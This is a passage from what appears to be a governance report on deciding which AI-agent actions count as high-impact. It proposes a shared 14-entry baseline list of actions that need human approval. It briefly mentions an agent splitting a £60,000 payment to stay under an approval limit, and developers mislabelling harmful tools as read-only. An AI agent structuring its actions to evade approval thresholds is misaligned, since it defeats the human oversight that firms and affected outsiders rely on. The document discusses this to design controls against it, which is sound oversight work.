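Suppose a firm owes a self-employed electrician £10,000 for rewiring a building, and its agent sends the money to somebody else's account. The table shows how much this matters to the example retailer and to a bank with yearly revenue of £20 billion. It multiplies the retailer's money thresholds by 1,000 for the bank, because the bank's revenue is 1,000 times as large.

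| | Retailer | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | £20 million | £20 billion |
| £10,000 as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 0.00005% |
| Loss that would rate 4 for money | £50,000 | £50 million |
| Money rating for this payment | 3 | 1 |
| People rating, for the electrician | 3 | 3 |
| Highest of the two ratings | 3 | 3 |

A threshold that grows with revenue makes sense for the firm's own losses. A £10,000 loss might mean the retailer can't buy a new van, but it would hardly affect the bank. If the bank used the retailer's fixed amounts, its approvers would spend their time reviewing sums too small to matter to it. The gap between the two money ratings therefore reflects a real difference in how much each firm can afford to lose.

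The same threshold makes no sense for the electrician. The firm still owes him £10,000, but until it pays again he is short by that amount, whoever sent the payment. If he takes in £60,000 a year, that is two months' revenue, and he may have to borrow to pay for materials. If the bank chose to count only its own loss, it would rate the payment 1 and nobody would receive a notification.

A firm's size can even make the problem worse for outsiders. Suppose one payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong account at both firms. The retailer, paying 20 tradespeople a day, misdirects a payment about once every 500 days, while the bank, making 200,000 such payments a day, misdirects 20 daily. At £10,000 each, a day's errors total £200,000, or 0.001 per cent of the bank's yearly revenue, so the bank could easily ignore them even though they put 20 people a day in difficulty.

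The bank has one legitimate reason to give the payment a lower people rating. If it reliably spots a missing payment within hours and sends a replacement the same day, the electrician suffers much less. The retailer might spend three weeks arguing with its own bank before paying him again. The two firms would then rate the payment differently even under a shared definition, because the electrician would wait much longer for the retailer's replacement.

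For this reason, a percentage of revenue suits the firm's own losses, while a fixed amount suits other people's losses, since it doesn't depend on how rich the firm is. A fixed amount is still crude, because £900 can matter more to a tenant who is behind on the rent than £10,000 does to a large building contractor.

### Reversibility and law

Organisations also differ in their ability to undo an action. Suppose agents at two firms each remove a rule from a firewall, the software that decides which network connections to allow. One agent can switch the rule off and on again, but the other can only delete it, and an engineer would have to rebuild it from a saved copy. The guide for security leaders would call the first change a write and the second a delete. A shared definition would keep that difference, provided both firms had tested their way of undoing the change.

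Law can also change an action's rating. Suppose an agent wrongly sends a mailing company 200 people's names and telephone numbers. For the retailer, these are ordinary contact details, which rate a 4 only when at least 500 people are affected. If a clinic's agent sends the same data, it also reveals that all 200 people are patients. A list of patients counts as health details, so the clinic's mistake would rate a 4 even on the retailer's scale. Stanford University notes that errors by its internal agents could breach HIPAA and FERPA, the US laws that protect health information and student records.

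A difference in law should affect the rating for legal duties, but not necessarily the rating for harm to people. If a clinic's AI agent leaks a patient's health data, the clinic may be fined in one country and face no penalty in another that has no law on health data. The patient suffers the same harm in both countries if her employer learns about her treatment. An assessor who rates the harm to people as low because the leak was legal has mistaken the clinic's low legal risk for a low risk to the patient.

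### Risk appetite

Two firms can agree about the damage an action could do and still handle it differently. Suppose two retailers both give a wrong £4,000 refund a score of 2 for money. One has just been defrauded and wants a person to approve every refund above £1,000. The other is growing quickly and accepts some losses in exchange for faster service. AWS explicitly lets each organisation decide, through its risk policy, whether a higher-risk action needs one reviewer, several reviewers or a check through a separate channel.

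A firm can legitimately choose how much risk to take with its own money, but this choice makes labels hard to compare. If "high-impact" means that an action needs approval, the same refund can be high-impact at a cautious retailer but not at a less cautious one, even though both give it the same damage rating. An outsider who sees only the label might conclude that the refund could do more damage at the cautious retailer. Risk appetite should therefore affect what a firm does at each rating, but not the rating itself.

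A firm's tolerance for losses is also a poor reason to expose other people to them. The fast-growing retailer can accept losing £4,000 of its own money now and then, but the electrician has not agreed to risk his £10,000.

### The case for local definitions

The best argument for letting each organisation decide what is high-impact is that the same action can have very different consequences. Shutting down a computer, for example, is more serious if the computer turns out to run an intensive-care monitor. The World Economic Forum points out that an agent's risk depends heavily on whether it can message outsiders, change records, export data or trigger payments. An agent therefore needs a separate ACAP for each workflow.

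An ACAP includes a register of "consequential events", which are those with a significant impact on, for example, finances, safety or reputation. For each event, the register records why the action matters, whether it is reversible, who approves it and where to escalate problems. No international body could fill in those entries, because they depend on how each workflow operates. The State of Oklahoma's standard for AI agents also relies on local knowledge. An authorised official approves an "action authority envelope" for each agent, which includes the thresholds and the actions that need further approval.

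A uniform list can also stop useful work. If the retailer adopted Stanford's list, it would need approval for every customer email, refund and update to its order records, which could take up to 50 hours of review a day. Stanford probably doesn't mean the list literally, because it gives patient-triage assistants as an example of an external-facing agent, and a patient with chest pain can't wait for somebody to approve each reply.

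IT-Online quotes Varma's warning that over-restricting simple agents slows work and drives "shadow development", in which staff build their own agents without telling the IT department. This is plausible, since Claude Code users found ways around permission prompts that came too often. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40 per cent of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident. This forecast is poor evidence for Varma's warning, because those failures would mostly come from too little control, and because Gartner sells advice on the subject.

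### The case for common definitions

People outside an organisation need to know what it means by "high-impact". Suppose the retailer is choosing between payment agents from two vendors, who both promise that "a person approves every high-impact action". The first vendor counts any payment above £100 as high-impact, and the second counts only payments above £50,000. The first vendor's agent would hold a mistaken payment of £30,000 for approval, but the second's would send it without approval. Both promises are true, and the retailer can't tell them apart without asking for the thresholds.

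Others who deal with many firms have the same difficulty:

- An auditor can check whether a firm followed its own definition, but a clean result may mean only that the definition was narrow.
- An insurer might have two clients that each report five high-impact errors a year. If one counts losses from £1,000 and the other from £50,000, the identical totals describe very different risks.
- A regulator that tracks high-impact incidents could see the number fall because agents had improved, or because firms had raised their thresholds.

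Firms also have a reason to define the term narrowly, because a high rating means more approvals and more paperwork.

The World Economic Forum recommends that each organisation map its agents' risk tiers to the risk categories it already uses. This helps the organisation's auditors compare its agents with its other systems, and avoids the need for a second process. But it also means that organisations with different risk categories will rate their agents differently. If a bank's category for a major loss starts at £50 million, its agents' top tier for financial loss will probably start there too.

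These differences cause problems when agents from two firms deal with each other. Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent orders £30,000 of chairs. Under the retailer's rules, the order has a money rating of 3, so it goes through and a manager receives a notification. The supplier requires a person to approve any purchase of its own above £5,000 and assumes that its customers do the same, so it starts cutting the wood in the belief that somebody at the retailer has checked the order. The World Economic Forum describes such mismatches between a buyer's agent and a vendor's agent as an emerging challenge, and its playbook offers no general way to resolve them.

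The arguments for local and common definitions can both be right, because every rating combines facts with a definition. The retailer is the best judge of facts such as whether its backups work, what a computer controls and how quickly it could pay the electrician again. It has no special insight into questions of definition, such as whether the electrician's loss should count or whether autonomy belongs in a rating of impact. When each firm answers these questions separately, buyers, auditors, insurers and regulators cannot compare the results.

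## Building a baseline list that several firms can share

Firms could agree on the definitions together while each assesses its own facts. Their baseline list would name actions that every participating firm treats as high-impact unless it records a reason not to. The retailer would still work out how much a mistake could cost it, but it would no longer decide alone whether changing a supplier's bank details needs approval.

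### Whether such a list exists

By late 2026, no standards body or government seems to have published a baseline list for agents' actions. Several have published something close:

| Body | Closest document | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Ten principles for agent identity, and planned sets of security controls | How to identify, limit and log agents |
| ISO | ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI through policies, roles and controls |
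| OWASP, a software security foundation | *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* | Types of security risk, such as misuse of tools |
| IMDA (Singapore) | *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* | Four kinds of checkpoint, with examples |
| European Union | Annex III of the AI Act | Uses of AI systems |

NIST may be the most likely to produce a list. It plans one set of controls for single agents and another for groups of agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still offered no draft of either on 20 October 2026, fourteen months after the concept paper. A week later, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles for NIST. The principles call for human involvement when the stakes rise, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. But organisations apply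 them according to their own risks, so two firms could follow all ten and still hold different payments for approval. A practice guide is due later, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* promotes industry-led standards, so a group of firms could propose a list there.

The World Economic Forum calls its ACAP an early contribution towards standardising how organisations authorise agents. But firms that adopted it would share only the record's format, because the owners of each deployment list their own consequential events. NHIMG, a trade source on software identities, writes that there is no universal standard for which agent actions need approval.

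### Lessons from four existing schemes

#### M-25-21

Memorandum M-25-21 governs how US federal agencies use AI. AGORA's database entry, *Memo 25-21* (2025), dates it to 3 April 2025. The memorandum has three parts that a baseline list also needs: a definition, a list of cases presumed to be high-impact, and a way to make and record exceptions.

An agency's use of AI is high-impact if it could have significant effects, particularly if the AI's output is a basis for decisions about people's rights, opportunities, services or safety. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that agencies must then test the system, assess its impact, monitor it and let people intervene. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents high-impact AI as a single category. This category replaced two separate ones, for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. In IAPP's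 *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, the policy analyst Quinn Anex-Ries expects a single category to be much easier for agencies because they now have only one decision to make.

Some uses count as high-impact unless an agency decides otherwise. They include decisions about federal jobs and, according to Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order*, the diagnosis and treatment of patients. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement. The law firm alert *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains that the agency must publish the waiver, track it centrally and report it to the White House budget office.

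A weakness of the presumption is that it applies only where AI is "a principal basis" for what the agency does. In a later memo, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) concluded that AI for evaluating job applicants is mostly not high-impact, because an official who independently reviews the data and reasoning provides the justification for the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* reports that OPM wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies, which had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Anex-Ries generally welcomed the guidance but objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being classified as high-impact.

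OPM's reasoning would be circular in a rule about approval, for the same reason that human review cannot lower an action's tier. A baseline entry should therefore describe what the call could do if nobody reviewed it.

The memorandum's wording still stands. A September 2026 presidential order requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but leaves earlier documents unchanged, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*.

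#### Annex III of the EU AI Act

Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and essential services. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
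- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless somebody properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for the exception. The provider judges whether the exception applies, but must document its reasons before selling the system and show them to regulators who ask.

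Hiring software shows why a fixed limit on exceptions matters. The AI Act can exempt an agent that checks whether applications are complete, because this is a narrow procedural task. An agent that ranks applicants by expected performance profiles them, so it stays high-risk under the Act even if a recruiter reviews the ranking. Under OPM's reading, a federal agency could often treat that same ranking agent as not high-impact. A baseline list should likewise state which exceptions are acceptable and which actions allow none.

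The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Firms can copy the structure, but there is no record yet of how companies use the exception under enforcement.

#### Base and environmental scores in CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, maintains it and published version 4.0 in 2023. The base score reflects qualities of the flaw that are the same wherever the software runs, such as whether an attacker needs a password. Each organisation can then adjust the score for its own environment, including how much it depends on the affected system.

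Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet shut down a program. Its CVSS base score is the same whether the program displays a shop's opening hours or admits patients to a hospital, but the hospital can record that it needs the program to stay available, while the shop may not need that. FIRST also asks people to label what a score includes. CVSS-B means the base score alone, and CVSS-BE means the score also accounts for the environment where the program runs.

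The retailer could store two ratings in the same way. The shared rating for deleting its order database would be "approval", while the local rating might be "notify, because the retailer restored this data from a separate backup on 3 November". A customer or insurer could then see the shared rating and why the retailer's own rating differs.

The environmental adjustment in CVSS takes work, and many organisations use the base score alone as if it measured their own risk. Firms could misuse a baseline list in the same way, by relying on it instead of assessing their own circumstances.

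#### Tool annotations in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Since March 2025 it has let a tool's developer attach four hints that other software can read:

| Hint | Question | Assumed answer if the developer gives none |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool only read? | No |
| destructiveHint | Could it destroy or overwrite something? | Yes |
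| idempotentHint | Does repeating the same call have no further effect? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with things outside a closed system? | Yes |

The cautious defaults are worth copying. If a developer forgets to label a tool, software will assume that it could destroy something.

But the hints cannot replace a baseline list. Developers write them for their own tools, so a malicious developer can label a harmful tool read-only, and the protocol's specification warns against trusting hints from an untrusted source. The hints also describe a tool rather than a specific call, and they leave out most consequences. For example, a developer could honestly mark a payment tool as non-destructive because it only adds an entry to a ledger, even though one call could send £80,000 to a fraudster. Firms can reasonably let a hint raise an action's tier but should not let one lower it.

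### The form of an entry

Each entry in the baseline list needs six fields. For a change of bank details, they could be:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Add or change |
| Object | An account that later payments will use |
| Condition | Payments to the account could reach the limit for large payments before the next check |
| Minimum tier | Approval before the call runs |
| Permitted exception | The payee entered the details through its own login, and the firm's software notifies the payee at an old address and holds payments for three days |
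| Evidence required | The number that the approver phoned and what the payee said |

The object and condition keep the entry narrow. On its own, "changing a supplier record" would include correcting the spelling of a street name. The exception relies on controls that software enforces, because "a manager usually looks at these" would repeat OPM's circular reasoning. For every entry, the firm should also log the approver's identity, the time and the reason, as AWS recommends for each oversight decision.

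Software also needs to be able to read the entries. *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, an unfinished draft from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, offers a good format. Each definition has a name, a version number and a machine-readable form. A 27-row table combines three ratings into one level, so the same ratings always give the same level.

The content of that draft is less suitable because it rates a whole system, and its "impact levels" mostly describe autonomy and influence. The lowest level is an assistant under human oversight, and the highest is a system that can direct others.

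### An illustrative list

The 14 entries below cover actions that appear in at least two published schemes, either by name or as part of a broader class. The amounts are examples. Every action requires approval except number 5, which is forbidden.

| No. | Action and object | Condition | Permitted exception | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide on somebody's benefit, treatment, job or essential service | The output settles the matter, or determines which cases a person looks at | It grants a benefit or service in full | The facts used, and how the person can appeal |
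| 2 | Pay, refund or order | One wrong call could cost the firm 0.25% of its yearly revenue, or leave an outsider £25,000 short | The money moves between the firm's own accounts | Payee, amount and running total |
| 3 | Add or change an account for later payments | Payments to it could reach a limit in entry 2 before the next check | The payee's own login, a notice to an old address and a three-day hold | The number phoned, and the answer |
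| 4 | Grant or widen access | The recipient could then do something else on this list | The recipient's approved role already includes the access | The role and the expiry date |
| 5 | Change the agent's own permissions | Always | None | A log of the refused call |
| 6 | Deploy software to production | Customers or staff depend on the system | The agent restores the last version that a person approved | Test results |
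| 7 | Change a security setting or infrastructure file | The change affects production | It alters only comments | The old and new text |
| 8 | Permanently delete business records | The firm needs them for orders, payments or a legal duty | The firm restored the same data from a separate backup in the past month | The date of that restore |
| 9 | Delete or alter logs or backups | Always | A checked copy exists where the agent cannot change it | The result of the check |
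| 10 | Send confidential data outside the firm | Nobody has approved the recipient for this type of data | None | The recipient and the data sent |
| 11 | Read secrets or regulated records | The result contains a password or token, or health details of more than 20 people | Software uses the secret without showing it to the model | The source and the number of people |
| 12 | Accept terms or sign a contract | The firm could not end the duty on its own within a month | The terms match an approved text | The terms as accepted |
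| 13 | Publish something, or send one message to many people | It goes to the public, or to 500 or more people outside the firm | The text is an approved template | The text and the number of recipients |
| 14 | Give another agent authority | The grant has no expiry date, or exceeds the giver's own authority | None | Who granted what to whom |

Entry 2 uses a share of revenue for the firm's own losses and a fixed amount for other people's. For the retailer, 0.25 per cent of revenue is £50,000, the same as its existing money threshold.

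Support for the entries varies:

| Category | Entries | Schemes that name such actions | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | Digital Transformation Agency, IMDA | Thin |
| Money | 2, 3 | AWS, IMDA, Digital Transformation Agency, Stanford University | Good for payments, thin for bank details |
| Access | 4, 5 | Stanford University, Dayos, Australian Cyber Security Centre | Good |
| Systems | 6, 7 | Stanford University, Dayos, Microsoft | Good |
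| Data | 8 to 11 | Australian Cyber Security Centre, AWS, IMDA, Stanford University, Microsoft, NHIMG | Good for deletion, thin for reading |
| Legal duties | 12, 13 | IMDA, World Economic Forum, Stanford University, Digital Transformation Agency | Thin for contracts |
| Other agents | 14 | Australian Cyber Security Centre, *DelegateGuard* | Thin |

Production deployments have some of the clearest support for inclusion on a shared list. Stanford University IT's *Best practices* bans agents from deploying to production without review, and Dayos does not let its agent deploy to production at all.

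Entry 3, on bank details, has less support than its importance deserves. It relies on two broad classes, Stanford's updates to systems of record and IMDA's editing of sensitive data. For contracts, IMDA wants approval for actions that may trigger liability, and the World Economic Forum says an organisation must explicitly grant the power to make binding commitments. Entry 14 depends on one official document and one research design.

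Requiring two schemes to name an action also excludes some dangerous ones. System resets are missing because only the Five Eyes agencies name them, but a hospital would be unwise to leave them out for that reason. Cancelling a stranger's booking is also missing, although that is what went wrong at the gym. The number of schemes that name an action reflects what guidance writers have thought of, and they may have borrowed from each other.

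The list also covers fewer external communications than AWS, IMDA, Stanford and NHIMG do, so that ordinary emails to customers can go out without approval. @IT's Japanese article *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊* reports that NIST has warned about reflex approvals, which a short list should reduce.

### Adding entries and recording departures

A firm may add its own entries if it marks them as local. An extra approval at one firm does not mislead anyone who relies on the shared list.

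If a firm does not follow a shared entry, it has to record that, even if it believes the entry was never meant for a business like its own. Suppose a pension company makes 600 lump-sum payments of more than £25,000 each day. Reviewing each for three minutes would take 30 hours. The company could record a departure like this:

> Entry 2 (version 1.0) allows payments of up to £100,000 to run without approval if the account has received this person's pension for at least a year. This affects about 600 calls a day. In the past year two payments went to the wrong account, and the company replaced both within a day. The finance director approved this departure on 2 November 2026. It ends on 2 May 2027 unless she renews it.

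An outsider, such as a customer, can judge that reason but would learn nothing from "Not applicable to our business." The end date matters because the finance director who agreed to the departure from the baseline may leave the firm, and the next one may not know about the agreement.

US agencies must publish their waivers, but a company that did the same could help fraudsters by telling them which payments nobody checks. It would be better for the company to show the full record to auditors, insurers and customers who agree to keep it confidential, and to publish only how many times it departed from each entry.

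### Testing whether firms agree

A shared list is useful only if firms apply it the same way. They can test this by separately rating the same written descriptions of actions. Each description should include the relevant facts, such as the amount, the recipient and the state of the backups, so that differences between the firms' own circumstances do not affect the ratings.

Suppose two firms rate 20 actions and each calls ten of them high-impact:

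| | Firm B: high-impact | Firm B: not high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A: high-impact | 7 | 3 |
| Firm A: not high-impact | 3 | 7 |

They agree on 14 of the 20, or 70 per cent. That sounds respectable, but two firms that each picked ten actions at random would agree on about ten. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two assessors, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

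A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here the firms agreed on four more actions than the ten expected by chance, out of a possible ten more, which gives a kappa of 0.4. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" but acknowledges that its divisions are arbitrary. If firm A holds an action for approval because it is high-impact, there is a three in ten chance that firm B would let it run. That is too much disagreement for a customer who wants both firms to hold the same actions.

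Twenty actions are also too few to estimate this kappa precisely. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.8. With 200 actions and the same rate of agreement, the interval would run from about 0.27 to 0.53.

The firms should include plenty of borderline and high-impact actions in the test, rather than draw actions at random from their logs. A random sample would mostly show that both firms can recognise harmless actions, such as a stock check. Suppose they rate 1,000 ordinary calls and each firm labels ten as high-impact, but only four calls are on both lists. They agree on 98.8 per cent of the calls because nearly all of them are harmless, but kappa is only about 0.39.

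#### Finding the entries that cause disagreement

Each firm called ten actions high-impact, so the six disagreements split three each way. Neither firm is stricter overall, and moving one firm's general threshold would not solve the problem. The firms need to sort the disputed actions by entry and compare the reasons that their assessors wrote down:

| Entry | Disputed actions | Stricter firm | Reason for the difference |
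|---|---|---|---|
| 12, accepting terms | 3 | A | A counts clicking "I agree" on a website, while B counts only signed contracts |
| 8, deleting records | 2 | B | B thinks the law requires the firm to keep old orders, while A does not |
| 13, messages to many people | 1 | B | B counts two batches of 300 emails as one message, while A counts them separately |

Entry 12 causes half the disagreements, so the firms should start there. If adding "including by clicking" settles all three cases, they will agree on 17 of the 20 actions and kappa will rise to 0.7. To settle the two disputes about old orders, the firms need legal advice more than clearer wording.

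The firms then have to test the new wording on actions that nobody has seen, because they wrote it to settle these three cases and a better score on them would prove little. With twenty actions spread over 14 entries, most entries get only one or two, so a suspect entry needs perhaps ten new actions of its own.

Better wording will not resolve every disagreement. If both firms read an entry the same way but one dislikes the result, that firm should record a departure from the list instead of interpreting the entry in its own way. With more than two firms, the same method works for each pair, and a firm that disagrees with all the others should be easy to spot.

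### Objections to a shared list

A shared list might encourage box-ticking, where a firm checks its agent against the 14 entries and considers nothing else. The firm would then miss the cancelled gym booking, which is not on the list. The retailer's own register limits this problem by holding any action that nobody has rated, and its thresholds still apply to everything else. A careless firm may adopt only the list, but it probably would not have written good thresholds anyway, and the list would at least make it hold large payments and deletions.

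A list can also lead to too much caution, which OPM thought had happened in hiring. Narrow conditions help because they let a firm show why an ordinary refund is not covered.

An agent, or the person instructing it, could split a £60,000 payment into two of £30,000 to stay under the retailer's limit. Running totals for each payee catch the second payment. Decisions can also be split, but they are harder to total. A firm could have its agent score job applicants and a manager click "reject" for those with the lowest scores, then claim that the agent decided nothing. Entry 1 therefore also applies when the agent's output determines which cases a person looks at.

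A baseline list will go out of date as agents get tools that no entry foresees, and official lists change slowly. The AI Act requires the European Commission to consider changes to Annex III once a year, and NIST's planned controls show how long a first draft can take. Whoever maintains a baseline list should be able to issue a provisional entry within days of a serious incident, then confirm or drop it at the next yearly review. Version numbers would let a firm tell its customers which version it follows, so they know which entries it has not adopted yet.

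The list will also go out of date more slowly if it describes actions instead of technology. The entry "Add or change an account for later payments" will mean the same thing whatever governments call the software that does it.

A firm with five employees has no compliance team, and the person who asks for a payment may be the only one who can approve it. Using the list is still less work than writing thresholds from scratch, and several entries may never apply. If the firm takes in £400,000 a year, the limit in entry 2 is £1,000. Approving a dozen larger payments a week, at three minutes each, takes 36 minutes. Vendors could reduce the work further by supplying the list as a default setting. The firm may have to record that it has no second approver, which its customers would probably want to know.

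Two firms can give an action the same label but control it differently. Both might hold a change of bank details for approval, but at one firm the approver phones the supplier, while at the other she clicks "yes" in two seconds. Kappa would show perfect agreement because it compares only the labels.

The list cannot remove this difference, but the evidence field shows some of it, because the second firm cannot list a phone call as evidence. A customer could also ask each firm how many planted errors its approvers catch. If the first firm's approvers catch 29 out of 30 and the second's catch 12, the customer can see a difference in error detection that the shared label would have hidden.
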